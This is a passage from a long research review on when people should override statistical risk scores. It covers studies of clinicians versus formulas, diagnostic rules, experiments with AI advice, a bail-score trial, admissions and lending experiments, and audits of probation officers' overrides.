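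The last row is the most relevant to dropout because it includes degree completion, and the two methods nearly tie there. But the human average rests on only 161 students in three studies. In one of these, with 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. Without that study, the average for human judgement falls to about 0.38, while the formula's stays at about 0.47. Only one of the three studies predicted whether students would persist at college, and there the correlation was 0.50 for the formula and 0.42 for academic staff. I would not put much weight on either the near tie or the formula's lead, because the samples are so small.

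### When people have more information than the formula

In most of Grove's 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl treat this as a bias in the clinicians' favour, because extra information might explain why clinicians predicted better than a formula but can't explain why they predicted worse. That reasoning is sound for comparing two ways of combining facts. But for a school deciding whether to let counsellors adjust scores, better predictions that came from extra information would be a real benefit.

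Interviews are the most common source of extra information, and in these studies people used them poorly. The largest academic sample in the analysis by Kuncel and colleagues comes from a 1947 study of 3,246 people, in which interviewers could see test scores before predicting academic achievement. Their predictions correlated 0.41 with the results, while the test scores alone correlated 0.50, so the interviewers would have predicted better by using only the scores.

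Interviews may still provide useful information. In a 1982 study of 47 job trainees, the formula and the assessors both used structured interviews and practical exercises, and the formula scored 0.39 against the assessors' 0.30. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well but combine it badly. They suggest, as a question for research, that assessors may respond too strongly to aspects of personality or demeanour that have no bearing on later performance.

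### Models of the judge

Formulas built without any outcome data help explain why formulas predict better than people. A researcher might ask a counsellor to forecast grades for 100 students from their records, then fit a regression that predicts her forecasts rather than the students' grades. The resulting model of the counsellor applies her average weights to every student in the same way. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and such models usually predict the outcome better than the person they imitate.

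Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, explain how this can happen with the lens model, a standard way of breaking down a person's accuracy:

r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²).

Here r is the correlation between her forecasts and the outcomes. Re is the same correlation for the best linear formula using the recorded facts. Rs measures her consistency, meaning how closely her forecasts follow her own average weights. G measures how well those weights agree with the best formula's, as the correlation between the predictions from the two sets of weights. C measures any further insight, as the correlation between the part of her forecasts that her weights don't explain and the part of the outcomes that the best formula misses.

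Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.9 and Rs is 0.8, and she has no further insight. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43. A model of her uses the same weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.54. She would need a C of about 0.23 to match her own model and about 0.35 to match the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small.

Kaufmann and Wittmann analysed 35 studies and found that the models were more accurate than the judges overall, with no clear sign that this depended on the field or the judges' expertise. The gains were mostly modest, with a median increase in correlation of 0.04 across the 39 results they list for medicine, business, education and psychology. The model was more accurate in 28 of these results, the judge in 10, and one was a tie. In education, the model was more accurate in all six results, by 0.04 to 0.17.

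The judges' best results came in a study of estimating patients' IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests. Clinicians did better than models of their own judgements by 0.14 and 0.17, and students with no clinical experience did so by 0.19. Both groups may have combined the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce, but this can't have been a skill learned through clinical practice. In another study of the same task, the model did better by 0.05.

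Consistency explains why a model beats the person it copies. It can't be the whole explanation for the results with ordinary formulas, because their weights also differ from the judge's. But exact weights seem to matter little. Kuncel and colleagues point out that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when the weights change, provided none of them changes from positive to negative. This helps to explain how Burgess could do so well by counting facts. For the same reason, Kuncel and colleagues reject the argument that organisations need human judgement because jobs change and formulas become outdated. Their conclusion goes rather far, because a correlation, like AUC, doesn't measure calibration, which a change such as the abolition of fees could ruin.

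A third explanation is that a regression's weights come from known outcomes, whereas people in most jobs seldom find out how their forecasts turned out. Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies that gave judges feedback, on the grounds that judges rarely receive it in real life. Lack of feedback would also explain why experience made so little difference in Grove's studies, since a counsellor with 20 years' experience may have made thousands of forecasts but checked very few of them.

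Most of the studies could not have detected private knowledge, so the low values of C are not strong evidence against it. The judges generally worked from paper profiles that contained the same facts the researcher put in the model. They had not talked with the student or heard any news from home. The studies therefore show that people seldom find much in the recorded facts that a weighted sum misses, but leave open what people could add from facts outside the record.

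### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Doctors do much better in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015). A diagnostic rule typically combines a few signs and symptoms to decide whether a patient probably has a disease or can avoid further tests. The review covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles, with 46 comparisons between rules and doctors. For each comparison, Sanders and colleagues looked at how many patients the rule and the doctors each cleared, and how many of those patients had the disease.

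The rule and human judgement missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons, and in 9 of those the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons. It missed fewer in 2, but only by flagging more people.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the trade-offs arose because doctors and rules used different cut-offs. A study of 607 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung shows how this works by testing one rule, the Wells score, at two cut-offs.

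| | Patients with a clot whom it flagged | Patients without a clot whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 54% | 76% |
| Wells score, lower cut-off | 79% | 57% |
| Wells score, higher cut-off | 59% | 78% |

At the lower cut-off, the rule seems safer than the doctors but more wasteful, and at the higher one the two are hard to tell apart. Someone who saw only the results at the lower cut-off could easily think the rule and the doctors differed in skill, when the rule was just more cautious.

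The choice of cut-off can't explain every result. In a study of 405 outpatients with a suspected clot in a deep vein, doctors correctly identified 76% of those who had a clot and 89% of those who did not. The figures for the Wells score for that condition were 62% and 72%. Moving the score's cut-off raises one of its figures but lowers the other, so no cut-off would have let it match the doctors on both.

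Several things may explain why doctors did about as well as the rules in this review, when clinicians so often did worse in Grove's studies. The review included only rules that researchers had tested on patients from a different time or place than the original data, which is a fair but hard test. The doctors had usually examined the patients in person. Many also filled in a structured form, sometimes including the rule's own items, which may have made their judgement more accurate than usual. However, 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the most common problem probably favoured the rules. I think the review is good evidence that a simple rule doesn't always beat a competent doctor, but weak evidence about the size of any difference.

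Four of the studies come closer to the question of overrides, because the doctors could see the rule's result and depart from it. They provide five comparisons with the rule alone, and the results are mixed:

- Among 277 emergency patients, doctors with access to the Geneva score, another rule for clots in the lung, flagged 89% of those who had one. The score alone flagged 72%. The doctors also cleared slightly more of the patients without a clot. Their advantage over the Wells score in the same patients was less certain.
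- Among 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, surgeons who had a risk score operated on all 256 who had the disease. The score alone would have missed about 25 of them, with almost the same number of unnecessary operations.
- In primary care, doctors who had a rule for clots in the leg cleared only 21% of 1,002 patients, when the rule alone would have cleared 50%. About 1.4% of the cleared patients had a clot in either case.
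- Among 1,974 people with possible neck injuries, both methods caught all 12 serious injuries, but the rule alone would have cleared 43% of patients and the professionals cleared 38%.

The surgeons and the emergency doctors apparently had information that improved on the score. The primary care doctors may have departed from it only because they were more afraid of a missed clot than of an unnecessary scan. No study in the review compared doctors who had a rule's result with doctors who did not, so the review can't show whether the rules helped them.

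### What a head-to-head comparison can't settle

Even Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, call the research one-sided in favour of formal rules. The research is also old. Kuncel and colleagues searched for studies up to 2008 and Sanders and colleagues up to 2013, so their reviews contain nothing on current machine-learning or language models. A more accurate model is harder for an unaided person to beat, but it may still lack facts that the person has, or fail to detect something in its own data, as the algorithms seem to have done in the X-ray study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah.

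People who override a score also choose which cases to change, whereas in the standard comparison people must judge every case. Grove excluded some studies in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. This makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves out people who predict only when they think they know something. A counsellor who accepts the score for 97 students and changes it for three is doing a different job from Sarbin's counsellors, who had to forecast grades for every student they saw.

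Nor does a person's accuracy on her own determine what she can add to a formula. Let r₁ be the formula's correlation with the outcome, r₂ the judge's, and q the correlation between the two sets of predictions. The best weighted combination of the two then has a correlation R with the outcome, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × q) / (1 − q²).

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues found average correlations of 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the judges. If q, the correlation between the formula's and the judge's predictions, is about 0.64, adding the judge's opinion leaves the correlation with performance at 0.44. If q is 0.3, that correlation rises to 0.47, and if q is 0, it rises to 0.52. The gap between judge and formula is the same in all three cases, so a comparison that reports only r₁ and r₂ can't show whether consulting the judge would improve the prediction.

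*Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* argues that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information exists and whether both have it, and proposes combining their predictions. The gains in the formula above assume that someone has calculated the right weights from past cases, but a counsellor who adjusts a score has to choose the weight herself for each student.

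## Experiments in which people see a score and may depart from it

A counsellor should give her own view of a student more weight, relative to the score, when she knows something that the records leave out. Laboratory experiments suggest that people vary this weight far too little from case to case.

### Mixing in fixed proportions

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The paper calls this naïve advice-weighting. It led participants to follow the algorithm too closely when they had such information and depart too far from it when they didn't,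 which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Suppose two students both have a dropout score of 40%. The counsellor knows that one of them has signed a contract for a full-time job, and she correctly puts that student's risk of dropping out at 80%. For the other she has only the records, from which the model predicts better than she does, and she forecasts 60% when the true risk is 40%. If she averages her own forecast with the score each time, she gets 60% for the student with the contract, which is too low, and 50% for the other, which is too high.

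No single weight would have given her both. To see how much error this adds, suppose all her students have a score of 40%, and a decisive fact is as likely to raise a student's risk to 80% as to lower it to zero. Her own forecasts are exact when she knows such a fact and off by 20 points when she doesn't. The table shows the average squared gap between her forecast and the true risk, which is the part of the squared error that a better forecaster could avoid.

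| How she forecasts | Decisive fact for 1 student in 10 | Decisive fact for 1 student in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.0160 | 0.0016 |
| Own view alone | 0.0360 | 0.0396 |
| Half and half | 0.0130 | 0.0103 |
| Best fixed mixture | 0.0111 | 0.0015 |
| Score, changed only for a decisive fact | 0 | 0 |

If decisive facts are fairly common, averaging the score with the person's own estimate beats using the score alone but leaves most of the avoidable error. If they are rare, averaging produces more than six times as much avoidable error as using the score alone, and even the best fixed weighting of the two hardly improves on the score. Nearly all the possible gain comes from knowing when to depart from the score.

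Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried two remedies. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those facts. This makes sense, because knowing the inputs discourages people from counting the same fact twice. Getting participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information cut the error by 34%. The participants were online volunteers predicting sales, who know less about their cases than a school counsellor does and are less attached to their own opinions, so the gains may differ in size in a school.

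Older experiments mostly measured how much people rely on algorithms overall. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Both can be true, but if people rely on the algorithm in the wrong cases, that matters more than how much they rely on it on average. Sele and Chugunova found signs of this problem in a 2024 experiment, where people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

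### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz ran a more realistic experiment with professional radiologists in 2023. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information that the AI did not use, such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved their diagnoses. Confident predictions from the AI also helped, but uncertain ones made diagnoses worse, so the predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses.

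According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), two mistakes can explain why the radiologists departed so far from Bayes' rule. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored the correlation between the two.

A made-up case shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. The AI detects a shadow on the image that is four times as common among patients with the condition, which brings the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. The radiologist sees the same shadow, which tells her nothing new, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she treats her own reading as separate evidence, she multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 4, or 80%. If she also discounts the AI, so that its reading only doubles the odds, she gets 8 to 4, or 67%,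 because the discounting partly offsets the double counting. But if the AI detects a shadow that she missed, discounting it leaves her at 2 to 4, or 33%, instead of 50%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model along these lines, in which the effect of AI assistance depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows and how badly the person combines the two. An AI that mostly repeats what the person knows can make decisions worse, because it adds little information and the person may mistake it for independent confirmation.

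Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes, it is best to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's help. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction in the uncertain cases added a negligible amount to the gain from automating the confident ones.

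Automating the algorithm's most confident scores is sensible where people rarely know more than the algorithm, but riskier where they often do. An algorithm can give a confident score because it lacks a decisive fact, such as the professor's broken leg. The radiologists did better with contextual information, which suggests that such facts were useful in their work. A school that automated its most confident scores would need another way to take account of news about a student.

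### The average across experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by about 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate.

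People who mix their own judgement with the AI's in fixed proportions would produce much the same pattern. If someone's judgement is poorer than the AI's and rests on the same facts, mixing it in will usually make the forecast worse. The better of the two is also a demanding standard, because an institution has to know beforehand which one that is. The average depends on how many of the experiments gave people information of their own, so it can't show what happens when they have it. Trials in real institutions are more useful for that, because the professionals there meet the people they decide about or read far more about them than the algorithm is given.

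### A bail judge with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. For a random half of cases, researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on the person's age and criminal history. It rates the person's risk of missing a court date, committing any new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

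The judge disagreed with the recommendation fairly often, and usually in the direction of leniency.

| | Judge and score agree | Judge more lenient | Judge harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Judge saw the score (948 cases) | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail (about 25% of cases in one group and 26% in the other). So the score seems to have influenced which people had to post bail.

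It is harder to find out whether the decisions became more accurate, because of selective labels. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. The trial avoids this problem when comparing its two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 750 in each on a signature bond. Without the score, 180 of them commit a new crime and 570 don't. With the score, 170 do and 580 don't. Because a lottery formed the groups, each contains about the same number of people, N, who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The number who had to post bail needlessly is N − 570 without the score and N − 580 with it, a difference of ten people whatever the value of N. Adding the ten fewer crimes, the score would have prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

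Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's mistakes for any of the three outcomes when the judge saw the score. An earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people went on to do. The judge also did not get better at choosing when to override the score. Among people for whom it recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge rightly released someone.

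The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, though. Agreement rose by only 5.6 percentage points, so a net of about 56 decisions per 1,000 moved towards the score. If 60% of these changes were right and 40% wrong, mistakes would fall by about 11 per 1,000. A trial with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group can't reliably detect a difference that small. The trial is good evidence against a large improvement, perhaps mainly because the judge changed so few decisions.

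The researchers also asked what would have happened if the score had decided every case. The trial included no such group, so they calculated the range of results consistent with the data. In 195 of the cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, and those outcomes are known. In another 89, the judge set cash bail when the score recommended release, so nobody can know how those people would have behaved without cash bail.

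Suppose that 20 of the 195 committed a violent crime. Following the score would have avoided 20 mistakes but added 175 needless bail decisions, a net increase of 155 mistakes. The other 89 cases could add up to 89 mistakes, if all those people would have committed violent crimes, or remove up to 89, if none would have. So following the score would have made between 66 and 244 more mistakes, and the judge did better whatever the missing outcomes were. Suppose instead that 60 of the 195 missed a court date. The net increase is then 75, and the range runs from 14 fewer mistakes to 164 more, so the comparison is inconclusive. The real calculation works the same way but uses data from the other half of the trial to narrow these ranges.

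Letting the score decide would have led to more needless cash bail for all three outcomes, and to significantly more mistakes overall in predicting violent crime. The data clearly favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as missing someone who went on to commit a violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as missing someone who failed to appear in court. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

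They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. But no one had trained it on the outcomes of past cases in the county, so we can learn little from its failure about how well a model built for the purpose could do.

### Why the judge did better than the score

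Other research finds that algorithms would make better bail decisions than judges. The best-known example is a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Ben-Michael and colleagues cite. The Dane County trial's result conflicts with this research less than it appears to, mainly because the trial tested a recommendation, which includes a cut-off.

In cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge set it 25.2% of the time. Only about 5% of people in the trial were later accused of a new violent crime. Even if all of them had been given cash bail, bail would have been needless in at least 31% of all cases under the score's recommendations and at least 20% under the judge's decisions. Releasing everyone would have produced fewer mistakes than either, in only about 5% of cases, ignoring any crimes that detention prevented. When an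 outcome is this rare and needless bail counts the same as releasing someone who is then accused of a violent crime, the more lenient decision-maker almost always makes fewer mistakes.

Studies that favour algorithms generally test something different, which is whether a model that released as many people as the judges did would choose safer people. A score could well rank people better than the judge does and still lead to recommendations that are too strict, just as the Wells score for blood clots looked wasteful at its lower cut-off. But a stricter rule should at least miss fewer people, and in Dane County the difference in misses was generally not statistically significant, so the cut-off may not be the score's only weakness.

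The algorithms also differ. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple formula with a short list of inputs, whereas researchers who compare algorithms with judges often train a flexible model on many thousands of local cases. The judge presumably also learned things at the hearing that the score's inputs didn't include. Research on bail records suggests that some judges override scores much better than others, so a trial in one county's court can't show how judges do in general.

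Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that would show the judge the score only when it helped. The best rule they found showed it only when the violence flag was on and the other two ratings were fairly high. This would have cut the share of mistakes by one percentage point compared with never showing the score. A similar rule for when to follow the recommendation lowered the share of mistakes by 0.4 points, under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing outcomes.

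### Admissions officers and two equally good models

The judge's decisions moved slightly towards the score. Admissions officers seem to have been influenced even less in a trial at a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that the university had made standardised tests optional and wanted another signal to help officers decide where to spend their time. Researchers trained two models on past applications to predict admission, one using a single year's data and the other using two years'. Both ranked applicants well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on data from the 2020–21 cycle.

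Each of 19,545 applications had a score from 1 to 10, and a lottery decided which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points. If the officers relied on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers saw their higher score.

Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was well within the range of chance, and it didn't grow steadily as the models disagreed more. When the scores were five points apart, showing the higher one seemed to help applicants if it came from one model and hurt them if it came from the other, which looks like noise in small groups.

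The officers and the models used many of the same grades, essays and activities, so they would have agreed much of the time even if nobody had looked at the scores. Without the lottery, someone could easily have concluded that the officers followed the scores, because admission rates rose steadily with the score on their screens.

The trial can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Its margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, which on a base of 4% would be a quarter more admissions. Officers may also have used the score to decide which applications to read early. The trial would detect this only if it changed who got in. Since every application had a score, the trial also doesn't show how officers would have decided without one.

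The trial tested whether officers' decisions were independent of the score, so an officer who admitted applicants at random would have passed. It could not test whether the decisions were accurate, because it had no measure of success, such as grades at the university. The models were trained to predict who would have been admitted in earlier years, so a high score meant that an applicant resembled people the university used to accept. An officer who ignored the score might have been using the recommendation letters, which the models could not process, or might have been inconsistent.

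The researchers offer two explanations that their data can't separate. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a gap of a point or two as meaningless. The second would have been a sound response, because the scores changed so much with the choice of model. The difference matters to a school that wants its counsellors to correct a dropout score. Officers who dismissed only small gaps understood the score's limits, but officers who gave the score little weight might have ignored an excellent score just as readily.

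### Lenders with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) varied how easily lenders could adjust a model's recommendation, whereas the bail and admissions trials varied what professionals saw. The lenders were 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods after delivery. They used Credit2B, an online platform where a neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time. The platform then recommended a credit limit.

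At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders gained a slider next to the recommended limit. An email and a webinar told them to move it up or down if they had private information about a customer. The other lenders saw no change. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Lenders in both groups were already departing from the recommendations. The amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although many companies had internal controls that restricted departures. The slider made it easier to get a change approved because it altered the credit report that many lenders needed for their files. After it was introduced, departures rose by 18% more among lenders who had it than among the others. The trial therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, and can't show how the model would have done if everyone had followed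 it.

The lenders with the slider did not lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores. This is unusual because research on lenders' private knowledge has concentrated on how it helps them avoid bad customers. The biggest departures tended to involve customers a lender had recorded comments about in the previous year, which is consistent with lenders using what they knew.

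Overall, the customers of lenders with the slider went on to pay more promptly and to have better credit scores. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, similarly reports that in the published version of the study, departures from the recommended credit line preceded larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, lenders with and without the slider did equally well. This is probably because the model had little data on the most obscure firms, while lenders who dealt with them regularly knew a lot about them.

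Discretion made credit risk worse where several lenders were competing for the same customer. These lenders also saw a larger rise in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, which would reflect different aims rather than a forecasting error. But the data don't include the lenders' reasons, and some may have convinced themselves that the risk was lower because they wanted the sale.

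The study has other limitations. The platform didn't store the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They followed loans only until February 2019, about three months after the launch, which is a short time to judge credit risk. The finding about obscure firms comes from dividing the data into smaller groups, and such results often fail to replicate. One of the researchers also sat on the platform's advisory board.

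In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which counts against the view that human judgement adds most in hard cases. The algorithm's advantage was also larger at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

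The two trials may point in different directions because a case can be hard without the person knowing anything special about it. A supplier who has traded with an obscure firm for years has facts that the model lacks, while an underwriter with a complicated application may only have more ways to misread the same file. Consistent with this, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found in records of small-business loans that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database. They added less where their own incentives interfered. The study relied on loan records, though, and officers may have gathered soft information mainly where it was likely to help.

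The instructions that come with a score may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Costello and colleagues gave their lenders a similar prompt along with the slider, so their results may be due partly to the reminder to think about private information and partly to the freedom to use it.

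### The limits of random assignment

Random assignment makes the groups being compared alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the score or the slider. Ordinary comparisons are hard to interpret because lenders who choose to use discretion probably know their customers better, and judges who consult a score may have harder cases.

Even when cases are randomly assigned, the score can affect decisions in the comparison group. The same Dane County judge decided cases with and without the score, and may have learned from it which facts to look for. If so, the judge's decisions without the score also improved, and the trial would understate the score's value. Effects can also change over time. The sentencing judges whom Stevenson and Doleac studied used risk scores less over the years, which a trial lasting a few months would not have detected.

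Random assignment does not settle how to measure success. The Dane County result depends on how harmful a needless bail decision is considered relative to a missed crime, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In Green and Chen's laboratory experiments, the risk assessments also changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other considerations. A score might therefore improve someone's forecasts but lead to decisions that a policymaker would like less.

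None of these trials assigned individual overrides at random, which is their biggest limitation for the question of when to adjust a score. The researchers randomised whether people saw a score, the choice of model or access to a slider, and measured the average effect over all cases. An average effect of zero could mean that the overrides made no difference, or that good and bad ones cancelled out. People choose which cases to override, so comparing those cases with the rest reintroduces the selection bias that randomisation was meant to remove.

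A school could test overrides by using a lottery to decide which ones take effect. Counsellors would propose changes as usual, for instance that a student with a score of 40% should get a place in a tutoring programme reserved for those above 50%. Comparing students whose proposals were carried out with those whose proposals were not would show what the overrides achieved, whatever the counsellors' reasons for proposing them. To find out whether the counsellors also forecast better than the score, the school could look at the students whose proposals were not carried out, since the overrides would not have affected their outcomes.

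Such a test would be slow. If about half of these students would otherwise drop out, a school would need nearly 800 proposed overrides to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups. It would also have to withhold help from students whom a counsellor had singled out, which is easier to defend if places are short anyway. These obstacles help explain why most evidence on individual overrides comes from records of decisions that professionals made in their ordinary work.

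## Records of overrides in criminal justice

Probation and parole services hold some of the largest records of individual overrides. An officer scores a person with a risk tool, which adds up points for factors such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and converts the total into a risk level. The officer can then change the level, which usually determines how closely the service supervises the person. The service keeps both levels on file, so researchers can check a few years later which one better predicted new offences.

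### Accuracy before and after an override

In Ontario, staff overrode the tool's risk level for 15.4% of 40,539 people, raising it in 94.1% of those cases. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, found that the levels generally predicted reoffending less well after the overrides than before. They give a good example of when lowering the level would make sense, a woman with a high score who is physically incapacitated. This is very close to Meehl's broken leg example. But only about 6% of the overrides lowered the level, so either such cases were rare or staff seldom acted on them.

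The largest audit covers 259,571 people under the supervision of US federal probation officers. The officers' tool gives each person up to 18 points, and the total determines which of four risk levels they are placed in. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, nearly always upwards. Some of these were policy overrides, which the rules allow for certain categories of people, mainly those with convictions for sexual offences. The others were discretionary, and the officer had to justify them in writing and get a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) calculated how well the levels predicted whether people with overrides would be arrested again within two years.

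| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sexual offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall to 0.51 is weak evidence about officers' knowledge, because under the sexual-offence policy they moved 93% of these people to the highest level. The AUC counts a pair of people at the same level as half right, so when nearly everyone shares a level it is close to 0.5, whatever the officers knew. This row tests a blanket rule about a type of offence, and it does so using arrests for any crime, although the policy was presumably aimed mainly at sexual crimes.

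The discretionary overrides are more relevant because an officer had to give reasons for departing from the score. The next table shows the share of those 13,228 people who had a new arrest, first by the tool's level and then by the officer's.

| Level | New arrests, by the tool's level | New arrests, by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% of 6,851 people | 9.7% of 175 people |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% of 4,426 people | 7.6% of 5,169 people |
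| Moderate | 29.3% of 1,919 people | 18.1% of 3,731 people |
| High | 18.8% of 32 people | 21.7% of 4,153 people |

The tool's levels separated people well, leaving aside the 32 people it rated high, and the officers' levels did so less well. The tool had rated low nearly all of the 5,169 people officers placed at low/moderate, and 7.6% of them had a new arrest. That is almost the same as the rate for everyone the tool rated low, and far below the 20.6% for those it rated low/moderate.

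The officers' written reasons suggest one explanation, which is that they may count some risk factors twice. Of the justifications that Cohen and colleagues could code, 25% cited a drug or alcohol problem, the most common reason, and 10% cited criminal history. The tool already gives points for both. An officer who raises someone's level because of a long record may therefore be making the same mistake as the counsellor who cut a student's forecast because of attendance that the score already included.

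However, an AUC calculated only for overridden people can't show whether they were riskier than their scores implied. If officers raised everyone in the group by exactly one level, the order within the group would stay the same, and so would the AUC, whether or not the increase was justified. Testing this requires a comparison with people at the same original level whom officers did not override. Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier audit of 58,524 federal assessments made this comparison and found similar reoffending rates in the two groups, which suggests that the officers had not picked out people who were riskier than their scores.

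Their own paper also matches people with overrides to people with similar scores who had none, and finds that the odds of a new arrest were nearly 60% lower for those with overrides. But the calculation holds the final supervision level constant, so it compares someone whom an officer moved up to "high" with someone who scored "high" in the first place. The result shows that the two don't belong on the same level, but not that people with overrides were less likely to be rearrested than their scores suggested.

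Other audits mostly point the same way. Cohen and colleagues describe several of them:

- In a 2012 Canadian study by Wormith and colleagues, staff overrode the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a close relative of the Ontario tool, for 35% of 1,905 people with convictions for sexual offences and 15% of 24,245 others. Prediction got worse on every measure of reoffending.
- In a 2016 study of young Canadians by Schmidt and colleagues, staff raised the level for 74% of those who had committed sexual offences and about 42% of those who had not. Prediction got worse in both groups.
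- In Ohio, staff overrode the tool for 7% of about 11,000 young people. Prediction got slightly worse, by an amount that could be due to chance.

At a youth centre in Québec, by contrast, staff overrode the tool for 200 of 597 young people. AUCs were slightly higher afterwards, by 0.005 to 0.046 depending on the type of offence and the follow-up period, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Although the overrides did no visible harm to prediction, they moved 181 young people to a higher risk level, often before the judge had passed sentence.

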